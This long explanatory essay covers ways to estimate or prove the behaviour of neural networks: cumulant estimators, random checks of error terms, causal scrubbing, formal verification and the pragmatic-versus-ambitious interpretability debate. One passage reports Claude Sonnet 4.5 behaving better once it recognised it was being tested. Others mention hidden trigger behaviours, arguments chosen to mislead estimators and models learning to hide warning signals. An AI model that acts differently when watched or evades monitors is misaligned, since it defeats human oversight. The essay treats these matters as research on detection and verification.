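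They know of no estimator with all these properties, and their best candidate fails on a simple case. Suppose X, Y and Z each have mean 0 and variance 1, the covariances of X with Y and of Y with Z are both 0.9, and the covariance of X with Z hasn't been calculated. If the estimator assumes the missing covariance is zero, its estimate for the average of (X − 2Y + Z)² is 6 − 3.6 − 3.6 = −1.2, although the average of a square can't be negative. Using 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 instead gives 0.42, which is possible. They know how to choose good values in cases like this one, but not in general with a reasonable amount of computation.

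### A mean and a variance through a ReLU

An invented network illustrates such an estimate. Its 100 inputs are random numbers between −1 and 1, and each of its 100 ReLU neurons reads all of them with weights of 0.1 or −0.1. The output is a ReLU applied to the weighted sum of the neurons, half with weight 0.1 and half with weight −0.1.

For a linear step, the estimator multiplies each mean by its weight and each variance by the square of its weight, then adds them up, treating the terms as unrelated. A neuron's input is a sum of many small terms, so the estimator treats it as a bell curve. If the curve has mean 0 and standard deviation σ, the ReLU's output has

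mean = σ/√(2π) ≈ 0.40σ

variance = σ²(1/2 − 1/(2π)) ≈ 0.34σ²

Researchers have had similar formulas for other means since at least 1999. The table compares this calculation with interval bound propagation, the simplest of the verification methods described earlier.

| Step | Estimated mean | Estimated standard deviation | Guaranteed interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| One input | 0 | 0.58 | −1 to 1 |
| One neuron before its ReLU | 0 | 0.58 | −10 to 10 |
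| One neuron after its ReLU | 0.23 | 0.34 | 0 to 10 |
| Weighted sum of the neurons | 0 | 0.34 | −50 to 50 |
| Final output | 0.13 | 0.20 | 0 to 50 |

If the signs of the first layer's weights are random, the neurons are only weakly related, and the estimate of 0.13 is usually right to within several percent. The interval is also correct, but it gives almost no information about the average.

Suppose that the 50 neurons with positive output weights all have the same input weights, and that the other 50 have those weights with the signs reversed. If z is the input to a neuron in the first group, the weighted sum is 5 ReLU(z) − 5 ReLU(−z) = 5z. This sum has a standard deviation of 2.9 instead of 0.34, and the average final output is about 1.15, nearly nine times the estimate. The input that makes z equal 10 gives an output of 50, so the interval's upper limit is exact for this network.

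An estimator that also tracked the covariance between neurons would find the correct spread of 2.9. Tracking every pair takes more computation, so the estimator can track only the pairs listed as important in an argument and set the other covariances to zero. A mechanistic explanation could supply that list.

### Beating sampling at equal cost

Covariances describe pairs of neurons. Higher-order cumulants describe groups of three or more and measure how far the activations depart from a bell-shaped distribution. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) presents an estimator that carries cumulants up to a chosen order through a network layer by layer, using its weights and without running it on any inputs.

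They tested it on ReLU networks with random, untrained weights and normally distributed inputs. The task was to estimate each output's average over all inputs. The competing method ran random inputs through the network and averaged the results, and both methods had the same budget of floating-point operations. To measure the errors, the team approximated the true averages with about 17 billion samples per network.

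With 256 neurons per layer, the best versions had a squared error about 1,000 times smaller than sampling for two hidden layers, and 10 to 100 times smaller for four. With eight layers, they did worse than sampling once they tracked fourth-order cumulants. The estimator's computation consists mostly of large matrix products, but the smaller steps took up most of the running time, so it was often slower than sampling in wall-clock time. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports that the Center made no serious attempt to optimise the program.

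Wu and colleagues also prove that, at a fixed depth, the estimator needs less computation than sampling to reach the same squared error, by a factor equal to the network's width. The theorem assumes polynomial activation functions and a small enough target error. It concerns the average over random weights, so it doesn't bound the error for any one network.

The advantage was greatest for rare events. The researchers replaced the last ReLU with a test of whether a value exceeded 3 and estimated how often it did. Using about as much computation as 5,695 samples, the estimator had a relative error below 30% for events with a probability of about 2 in a million. That many samples would usually include no such event, so sampling would give an estimate of zero.

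The Center is still looking for better methods. jamesrahenry's *predicting a network without running* describes the Center's White-Box Estimation Challenge, which offers more than $150,000 in prizes for estimating the 256 outputs of random networks with a fixed amount of computation.

### Networks that have learned something

Random networks are a favourable case for assuming independence, because their neurons have no reason to be related except through shared inputs. Even so, Dunbar and Aaronson (2025), in *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, show that wide random networks have nearly independent outputs only if the activation function is nonlinear and averages zero on normally distributed inputs. ReLU averages about 0.4 on these inputs, so it meets the condition only if that average is subtracted.

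Training creates relations that the network depends on, such as the coordinated phases of the neurons that perform modular addition. The Center expects specific higher-order cumulants to matter in trained networks, so its estimator would need "advice" about which ones to track. Wu and colleagues suggest treating the weights as a structured part, which training selected, plus a random part. A compact proof similarly separates the explanation from a residual term, but it bounds the residual's worst case instead of estimating the residual.

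The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) states the goal as a conjecture called the matching sampling principle. For a network M with weights θ, there should be an explanation π, no longer than a constant multiple of the weights, that allows an estimator G to satisfy

(G(θ, π, ε) − E[M(x)])² ≤ ε² · Var[M(x)]

in about the time it takes to run the network on 1/ε² inputs. Sampling that many inputs gives the same expected squared error. An explanation could meet this condition by simply stating the answer, so the full version requires the estimator to answer randomly chosen questions about the network.

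The principle rests on the argument that a large departure from a default guess must have a cause. Suppose the default guess is that a circuit outputs 1 half the time, but it does so 49% of the time, and the gap is too large to be luck. Perhaps some gates share inputs, and an explanation can point this out. Or perhaps only 10 of the input bits matter, and the 1,024 possible cases happen to split unevenly. The explanation then names the 10 bits, and the estimator checks the 1,024 cases. This makes the principle plausible for simple circuits, but nobody has proved that every such gap has a short explanation. Wu and colleagues call a broad form of the conjecture bold because it implies that someone could estimate how often one chess program beats another without having them play.

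The estimator must also be "mechanistic", meaning that it deduces its answer from the network's structure. Suppose it runs the network on 100 of the 2ⁿ possible inputs and the output is 1 every time, but its explanation gives no reason to expect 1 on the other inputs. It should then estimate the average output as 100/2ⁿ, whereas ordinary sampling would estimate it as 1. The Center has no formal definition of "mechanistic".

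Unlike the explanations in the earlier sections, these may be as long as the network and as hard for a person to read, because only the estimator has to use them. A successful estimator could therefore predict a network's behaviour without helping any researcher understand it.

The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* describes estimators that by 2025 competed with sampling on several problems made of random parts. One such problem is finding the share of directions in space that lie on the correct side of a set of random planes. For trained networks, the Center reported only partial progress, on a network with one very wide hidden layer where only the second layer of weights was trained.

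Small trained networks are still difficult to explain fully. In January 2026, the Alignment Research Center released *AlgZoo*, a set of recurrent networks and transformers with 8 to 1,408 parameters, trained on algorithmic tasks, as test cases for full explanations. The largest one that the team more or less fully understands has 32 parameters, according to a summary of the release by 4o4-ai. In a copy of the announcement on LessWrong, the Center argues that researchers will probably need to explain networks with a few hundred parameters easily before they can explain models with billions.

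Tests on language models have so far favoured methods that still use samples. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) compared ways to estimate the chance of outputs too rare to appear in a random sample, using transformers with one to four layers. Methods that extrapolate from the activations did better than plain sampling, but importance sampling did best. It draws inputs that make the rare output more likely, then corrects the estimate to account for that choice.

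### Checking a random sample of the error terms

A researcher can also keep the structure of a compact proof and check only a random sample of the error terms. Suppose an explanation leaves a table of small errors, and the proof needs every entry to be below some limit. Checking 300 randomly chosen entries and finding them all small is strong evidence about the table as a whole. If 1% or more of the entries were large, the chance of missing them all would be at most

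0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049

so with 95% confidence, fewer than 1% are large. The size of the table doesn't matter, which makes this far cheaper than a full check.

The number of unchecked entries still matters. GPT-2's autoencoder has 24,576 features and about 302 million pairs, so 1% is about 3 million pairs. Showing that fewer than one in a million are large takes about 3 million checks. If exactly one pair is large, perhaps one that connects a trigger word to a hidden behaviour, 300 checks have about a one-in-a-million chance of finding it.

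Matrices allow a better random check. The attention scores in the largest-number network come from a product of four matrices, and multiplying them out takes the most computation. Let N be the difference between the true product and the explained part. The program can multiply N by a vector of random +1s and −1s, one matrix at a time, without calculating N. Every entry of N contributes to the result. In a row of 1,000 entries, a single entry of 10 among entries of 0.01 would give a result with a magnitude near 10, compared with a typical 0.3 without it. Computer scientists have checked matrix products this way since the 1970s. The random vector has to be chosen after the weights are fixed, because otherwise someone could choose weights that hide the error. The method also applies only to linear steps, and the errors of a nonlinear layer depend on the input.

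Anyone who accepts 95% confidence can test the network directly, without an explanation. If it answers 300 random inputs correctly, the same arithmetic shows with 95% confidence that its accuracy is above 99%. Random checks of the error terms are therefore more useful for grading an explanation than for certifying average accuracy. Random checks are least reliable on hard-to-find inputs where the model behaves very badly, and Filan told Gross that proofs matter most if such inputs may exist.

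### Causal scrubbing

In 2022, researchers at Redwood Research, a nonprofit AI safety laboratory, proposed causal scrubbing, a statistical test of a whole explanation. An explanation implies that some differences between inputs don't matter to a given part of the network. The test replaces that part's activations with its activations on another input that should be equivalent under the explanation, and checks whether the network still works.

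In the largest-number network, for example, the explanation implies that the attention head's contribution depends mainly on which number is largest. On the sequence 7, 52, 30, 11, a researcher would replace the head's output with its output on a random sequence whose largest number is also 52, such as 52, 3, 18, 40. For parts that are irrelevant according to the explanation, the replacement can come from any sequence. In a deeper network, the researcher works backwards from the output and makes a separate replacement for each part the explanation relies on. The researcher repeats this for many inputs and reports how much of the original performance remains.

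Causal scrubbing draws the values of the unexplained parts at random from real inputs, instead of using pessimal ablation as a compact proof does. In the four-input example, swapping the remainders among the inputs never shifts a lead by more than 0.2, so all four answers stay right. The explanation therefore scores 100%, compared with the 75% guaranteed by the proof.

Causal scrubbing only requires running the network repeatedly, so researchers can apply it to models for which every proved bound is vacuous. But it can pass a wrong explanation, because two mistakes may cancel on average or the replaced activations may work for a reason the explanation doesn't mention. It also tests only the distribution the inputs are drawn from, and a part of the network that matters on one input in a million will almost never affect the score. A wrong explanation is more likely to pass if someone searches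 for the explanation with the highest score, just as the circuit search in weight-sparse models found circuits that worked for the wrong reasons.

### Weights and arguments chosen to mislead

Heuristic estimates have a similar weakness. A proof is valid no matter who supplies it, but a true but selective argument can make a heuristic estimate worse. Suppose a sum has 100 unknown terms, 50 equal to 1 and 50 equal to −1. The default estimate of the sum is 0, which is correct. Someone who reveals only the positive terms raises the estimate to 50 without saying anything false.

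Inviting arguments for both high and low totals doesn't always help. If 30 terms equal 2 and 60 equal −1, the sum is again 0. After each side has revealed 20 terms, the estimate is 40 − 20 = 20, because revealing a 2 moves the estimate twice as far as revealing a −1. Christiano and colleagues reply that the estimates are still reasonable when nobody has cherry-picked the arguments, and that the problem seems to affect only badly behaved quantities. They say that if it affected quantities in general, it would call the whole project into question.

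The choice of weights can also make the estimates wrong. The cumulant method works on random networks because their low-order cumulants are the large ones, but someone who chooses the weights can make the high-order ones large instead. The Center proposes building the explanation during training. A program would track each update, record the structure it adds, and use no more computation than the training itself. The guarantee would then be that the estimates are accurate on average over the random choices made in training.

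The estimator would not check this explanation. The Center argues that checking is unnecessary because the average guarantee already covers the explanations the program produces. It adds that some true facts have no short proof. For example, if a training method tried many networks and kept one that is unusual by pure luck, the explaining program could only report this, without a short proof. Allowing the estimator to check the explanation would multiply its running time by the number of weights.

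This reply makes sense for a developer that trains its own model and runs the explaining program alongside training. It doesn't help an outside auditor who receives only the finished weights, whereas checking a compact proof requires only the weights and the proof. The explaining program also doesn't exist yet for realistic networks.

The estimators so far also need a formula for the input distribution, such as a bell curve, but the messages people send to a chatbot exist only as a large collection of examples. The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* lists this among the problems the Center's plan still has to solve. For inputs an attacker picks, the Center proposes to search for the distribution on which failures are most likely, estimate the failure rate there, and train the model to reduce it.

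There is also no settled standard for a valid estimate. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) proposes the further requirement that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. Comparing estimates with sampling is more practical, because anyone can run both methods and measure the errors, but it works only where sampling is feasible. In one of the Center's examples, a catastrophe requires three unrelated conditions, each with a one-in-a-million chance. An estimator that accounts for this can put the risk at 10⁻¹⁸, which is too low to confirm by sampling. If the conditions in fact always occurred together, the risk would be 10⁻⁶, a trillion times higher.

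## Whether proof-grade interpretability of frontier models is worth pursuing

An estimate of an event's probability is hardest to check when the event is very rare, and rare disasters are what people most want to rule out. A proof would not have that weakness. But the bounds researchers have for a whole language model are vacuous, even for one that only writes simple stories, so proofs about frontier models depend on methods that nobody has yet. Some arguments for pursuing them hold only if the work fully succeeds, while others require only that the attempt be useful along the way.

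### A score that a machine can't game

Interpretability researchers already delegate some investigations to AI agents, and they need a way to judge the results. Gross told Filan that a proof would give a very powerful optimiser a target it couldn't satisfy by cheating. His example was an OpenAI project in which one GPT model labelled the neurons of another. It is hard to know how far to trust such labels. If the labelling model instead had to prove a bound on the other model's performance, people could grade its understanding by the length of the proof and the tightness of the bound.

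This argument assumes that weaker scores are easy to game, and there is good evidence that they are. On weight-sparse models, the search for small circuits found one for a nonsense task that no model would have learned. The argument also assumes that a short, tight proof can only come from understanding the network. Gross said that finding proofs of reasonable size is in some sense "understanding-complete", but his evidence comes from a handful of very small networks.

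Filan worried that he might read a computer-generated proof and feel no wiser. Gross replied that the proof would at least establish that a compact explanation exists, leaving only the problem of translating it. People might also need to read only a small part of the proof. In the group-multiplication proofs, for example, a person could study the idealised network and leave the error terms to a machine.

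### What the theorem would say

Nobody can write down a formal definition of safe behaviour for a chatbot. Filan pointed out that a bound on a model's prediction error is no substitute, because it doesn't distinguish good answers from answers that only look good, or rule out a catastrophe on some rare input.

Gross suggested starting with a deliberately crude theorem. It states that for any input up to some number of tokens, a second model will classify the first model's output as not being, for example, a recipe for a bomb. The second model doesn't have to be very reliable, because the aim is to learn from the proof. A short proof would identify the parts of the first model that make its outputs look harmless, and Gross hopes that these are also the parts that make them harmless.

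With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ sequences of 100 tokens, nearly all of them gibberish. We would learn almost nothing about real requests from an average over all of them, so this theorem would have to hold for every sequence. Gross told Filan that his proof strategy also works for claims that no bad input exists, but that the bounds might be much worse. The proof would also have to cover two networks instead of one.

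A strict guarantee can be valuable even if the property it guarantees seems trivial. Gross's example was a web browser that provably never prints a document unless the user clicks the print button. The proof would also rule out attacks that let an outsider run any code in the browser, since such code could print a document. A proof that unprompted printing is rare would not rule them out. Filan concluded that a compact proof about a large model would establish so much that he had become more pessimistic about getting one, and Gross thought the pessimism was warranted.

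### Lessons from failed proofs

Trying to prove an explanation may still show researchers what they don't understand. Gross and colleagues admitted that their proofs about the largest-number network had not led to qualitatively new insights, but later attempts were more informative. Bounds of 0% led Wu and colleagues to discover that about half of their group-multiplication networks did not fit the explanation, and the crosscoder project drew attention to interactions between features that reconstruction error doesn't measure.

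Based on this work, Gross thinks interpretability researchers should concentrate on the nonlinear layers, which have been the hardest to compress, and try to explain the whole network on the whole dataset. When a study explains one behaviour on a few examples, as many do, running the explanation takes about as much computation as running the model on those examples, so the explanation compresses very little. Gross also says that diagrams of which features feed into which often leave out the calculation that connects them.

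Compact proofs can't rank explanations of a large model if every explanation gets a bound of zero. In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Leo Gao, first author of the study of weight-sparse transformers, describes the same problem across the field, where the strongest tests researchers can think of give every existing technique a score of exactly zero. Gao sees this as room for progress and wants researchers to adopt stricter tests step by step. Compact proofs would come late in that sequence, so for now researchers can use them to grade explanations of single layers and small networks, but not of frontier models.

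### Proofs with millions of lines

AI systems have become very good at writing formal proofs, many of them in Lean, a programming language in which a small program called the kernel checks every logical step. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous open problem in mathematics, found with the help of the company's model Claude. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, according to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*. A day later, the non-profit that develops Lean said it had run the code through the checker and had "full confidence" in the proof.

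The start-up AxiomMath has produced a proof library of similar length. Its agents turned the 7,654 pages of the Stacks Project, an open reference work on algebra and geometry, into about 16 million lines of Lean, according to UA.News' *AxiomMath announces verification of the Stacks Project*.

Gross expected something similar for software. Proofs about programs have traditionally taken 10 to 100 lines per line of code, so verifying Linux's 30 million lines would take 300 million to 3 billion lines of proof. In early 2025, he told Filan that AI models were already nearly good enough to write such proofs, which are long but mostly routine. The Riemann proof is about an eighteenth as long as his lower figure for Linux.

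This progress should make compact proofs much easier to find. Lean could verify the mathematical argument behind each checking program. AI agents could safely try thousands of designs, because a bad explanation only lowers the bound.

The computation needed to check a proof doesn't depend on who wrote it. For a crosscoder with a million features, checking could take about as much computation as brute force. An AI system could reduce the amount only by finding a better argument, as Yip and colleagues did with their integral.

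Formal proof software can also be slow to check proofs. Gross said that checking time often grows faster than the length of the proof, and that one proof in his doctoral work would have taken more than 4 million years to check. He attributes this to the software rather than the mathematics. By his estimate, no more than two performance engineers have worked on Coq, a proof assistant similar to Lean, in about 40 years. More engineers could probably fix much of the problem.

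More effort doesn't help if no short proof exists. If a network has memorised a random yes or no for each of a million inputs, the answers have no pattern, so any proof that the network gets them right has to deal with each input, as brute force does. AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* argues that it may be impossible to explain a terabyte-sized model briefly enough for people to grasp. Gross's general answer is that a network that handles new inputs well must treat many inputs alike. That is plausible for skills such as grammar and arithmetic, but less so for the isolated facts a language model has memorised.

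Even a simple algorithm can lack a short proof. Gross pointed out that a loop is a short program that can take an enormous number of steps, and a compact proof has to compress those steps. This could be a problem for models that solve hard tasks by working through many possibilities.

The limits on proof search may also be looser than computer scientists assumed. Verifying a ReLU network can be as hard as solving logic puzzles, and under the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the worst-case time to solve a standard kind of puzzle grows exponentially with its size. On 26 October 2026, OpenAI said its model had disproved the hypothesis and released the output for experts to study, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. Even if the disproof is correct, verification time could still grow too fast for large networks.

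The recent successes also weaken the claim that proofs bring understanding. Nobody can read 17 million lines, so the Riemann proof shows that the theorem is true without explaining why. Mathematicians have noticed the problem. In an October 2026 lecture at Caltech, Terence Tao called "further blind optimization of problem-solving alone" harmful to mathematics, according to The Indian Express' *As AI solves complex maths problems, researchers ask*. Anyone who wants to understand networks through proofs needs short ones, but the proofs that AI systems have become known for are long.

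A checker also guarantees only the statement written in its language. In September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to another famous problem, on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, as a paper with Lean code. A team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found that the code did not match the paper, although Hansen thinks the code does contain a solution.

A formal description of a neural network might not match the software that runs. In the 2024 talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds said that conclusions about a model are irrelevant if they treat a computer's rounded numbers as exact. This is probably too strong, since a proof can allow for rounding. *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) adds that people who use a chatbot over the internet can't tell whether the model that answers them is the one in the proof.

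### Proving things about the code an AI system writes

Gross thinks it makes much more sense to prove things about an AI system's outputs than about the system. For a critical task, he would have a general coding model write a much smaller program, then verify that program. When he spoke to Filan, he and Rajashree Agrawal, a co-author of the largest-number proofs, were founding a start-up to verify AI-written code. One of their first ideas was a tool that proves a program still behaves the same way after its code is reorganised.

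Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) propose a broader version of the idea in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. Each safety-critical AI system would have a mathematical model of the relevant part of the world, a formal specification of acceptable effects, and a verifier that certifies that the system meets the specification. They rank verifiers from level 0, which gives no quantitative guarantee, to level 10, which gives a proof short enough for people to read. Most compact proofs would be at level 9, which requires a sound bound.

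In one example from Dalrymple and colleagues, a language model translates a program from C to Rust, and a proof shows that both versions do the same thing. The proof doesn't depend on how the language model works. Dalrymple and colleagues also see a role for mechanistic interpretability in extracting algorithms from trained networks and turning them into code that a verifier can check. Michaud and colleagues did this for small recurrent networks.

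Dalrymple and colleagues argue for guarantees because tests miss failures. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users got around its safeguards within a day of its release. This is a good argument against relying on tests alone, but it supports proofs about code and proofs about networks equally. The choice between them therefore depends on which are achievable.

Critics of formal verification doubt that verified code is enough. Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a popular software-testing tool, likes verified software but doesn't expect ordinary programs to beat machine learning at the tasks it does best. Developers would therefore keep using some models that code can't replace. He also argues that a proof based on a world model still requires someone to show that the world model matches reality.

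*Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* illustrates this with the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers verified that the landing software had no internal faults, but the proof didn't cover the landing itself. By one analysis, software causes about 20% of the risk of failure in Mars missions, so even perfect software would leave the other 80%. A commenter replied that the post argues against stronger claims than those of Dalrymple and colleagues, who propose, for example, a DNA synthesiser that provably can't make certain pathogens. That proof doesn't require a simulation of the human body.

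Filan raised a more basic objection, that a capable but messy model might be the best choice for some high-stakes work. People still fly planes and direct air traffic, apparently because nobody has written a program that does the job as well. Gross conceded that the objection was plausible. Developers would then need AI systems that understand the model well enough to explain why it is safe.

| Subject of the proof | What a proof could establish | What it would leave open |
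|---|---|---|
| A deployed model, unchanged | A bound on average performance, vacuous so far for whole language models | Nearly everything |
| A model retrained to suit the proof | A useful bound, if retraining removes enough unexplained behaviour | Whether the new model is good enough to use |
| A program that an AI system writes | The program meets its specification on every input | Whether the specification is right, and tasks that nobody can turn into a program |
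| A device that an AI system controls | Certain events can't happen, such as the synthesis of listed pathogens | Harm by routes that the specification doesn't cover |

Proofs about the networks themselves are therefore worth pursuing only when the task is too hard for an ordinary program, the desired behaviour has a formal definition, and the stakes justify retraining the model. Parts of flying an aircraft might meet all three conditions, but most of what people ask chatbots to do would not, because nobody can formally define a good answer.

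### Full or partial understanding

Google DeepMind's interpretability team has stopped trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. Its *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) recommends picking problems that matter for the safety of advanced AI, trying the simplest methods first, and measuring success on practical tasks. The team wants its work to be useful within about ten years and considers the next two to five especially important.

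Its main example is a test of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model showed no misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's tests, but it had become much better at recognising tests and behaving well in them. Anthropic's researchers compared a single pair of prompts to find a direction in the model's activations, known as a steering vector, that represented awareness of being tested. When they subtracted it while the model ran, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. Sparse autoencoders did no better than this simple method. Nanda's talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025), about the team's change of course, uses the same example.

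The example shows that researchers with a very incomplete understanding of a model can repair a misleading test. But the correction was partial, so the true rate could be higher than 8%, and the method can't rule out other kinds of bad behaviour, which a proof would have to do. The example is therefore stronger evidence that partial understanding is useful than that guarantees are unnecessary.

Google DeepMind also lists reasons why a complete account of a model still looks far off. Features overlap inside the network, and dictionaries have errors that show no sign of disappearing. Models now produce long chains of reasoning and use outside tools. When a researcher disables one part of a network, other parts may take over its function. All of this would make a compact proof harder too. Neel Nanda, who leads the team, told the podcast host Robert Wiblin that the most ambitious vision for the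 field was probably dead. *Interview Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds* quotes him as saying he sees no realistic way to understand models well enough to give the robust guarantees some people want.

In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Gao defends the goal of full understanding by comparing it to a debugger, a tool that lets programmers watch a program run step by step. Programmers without one print out a few values at a time and can easily misunderstand the fault. Gao expects some partial methods to stop working as models change, and he thinks researchers who understand why a method works have a better chance of noticing when it is about to fail. As evidence of progress, he cites a weight-sparse circuit that needs about half a dozen neurons and attention channels, while a well-known 2022 circuit for a task of similar difficulty used more than two dozen whole attention heads.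 Gao acknowledges that the comparison isn't quite fair, because the sparse models were newly trained for the purpose.

One commenter on Gao's post argued that the goal was unattainable because answering a question about a model with certainty requires showing that no hidden structure anywhere in the model changes the answer, and no person can hold that much detail in mind. A compact proof partly avoids this objection, because a computer can check the details. The question is then whether there is a proof that a computer can check in reasonable time.

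Another commenter pointed out a weakness of partial methods. If developers train a model against a warning signal from its activations, the model may learn to hide the signal. The commenter thought full understanding might hold up better and wanted some of the field to keep working on it. A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* argued more generally that choosing research by its likely impact can steer people away from the most important work, since scientists like Newton and Darwin could not have predicted the uses of their discoveries. Someone replied that most progress comes from small improvements. Neither claim bears much on proofs in particular. Google DeepMind accepts that more ambitious work could succeed with time and investment, and Gao accepts that full understanding may be impossible, so the disagreement is mostly about what the next researcher should work on.

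Money and people have been moving towards other kinds of work. Google DeepMind's team has stopped pursuing full reverse-engineering, while Gao, who works at OpenAI, still argues for it in a personal capacity. AxiomMath raised $200 million in March 2026. Investors see a market for proofs about aircraft software, nuclear power plant software and chip designs, according to the Czech business report *Špičkový matematik se v noci rozplakal* in e15. Proofs about trained networks may still benefit, since the same AI systems and software could write and check them.

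### Smaller bets and revealing results

Some projects could be worthwhile even if nobody ever proves anything about a frontier model. One target is small control networks, which general verifiers can already check over every state the networks might encounter. Retraining such a network takes little computation, so developers could change it to suit a proof, and a mechanistic explanation might help when a verifier runs out of time. But researchers wouldn't learn how to deal with attention or language from these networks.

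Proofs could also target single components of large models. Ladner and Althoff already verify replacement networks this way, but their bounds for the later layers are too loose to be very useful. A better candidate might be a small classifier that checks a model's activations for signs of a dangerous request. The proof would show that its output doesn't change within some region of activations. That would make one safeguard more dependable without explaining the rest of the model.

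Compact proofs could also serve as a benchmark for interpretability tools. Researchers usually compare dictionaries by plotting reconstruction error against the number of active features. Gross told Filan that he would like to see the error plotted against the length of the proof each crosscoder would lead to. This comparison would favour dictionaries that make a model's computation shorter, and it wouldn't require a non-vacuous bound.

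That alone would not persuade Google DeepMind's team, which thinks ambitious work should show results on practical tasks. For example, the team recommends giving a model a hidden goal and testing whether researchers who don't know the goal can find it. Researchers could run this test with several dictionaries that have different provable error bounds. If people found the goal more often using dictionaries with tighter bounds, the team would have a practical reason to care about proofs. If the bounds made no difference, the case for the benchmark would be much weaker.

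The most informative success for proofs about whole models would be a useful bound on the loss of a small language model, from a proof that takes far less computation than brute force. The story model would be a good place to start, even after retraining. To be useful, the bound would have to be lower than the loss of a simple program that predicts each word from how often it occurs. Researchers could then test whether the bounds hold up on larger models. Such a bound should persuade sceptics more than another proof about arithmetic would, since much of their doubt comes from the slow progress on language models.

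A failure could now be informative too. When only a few people were working on compact proofs, a vacuous bound might have meant that nobody had tried hard enough. If AI agents spent months on a two-layer language model and found only vacuous bounds, it would be much more likely that networks trained in the usual way have no short proofs. The main hope for getting proofs would then be to retrain the networks.
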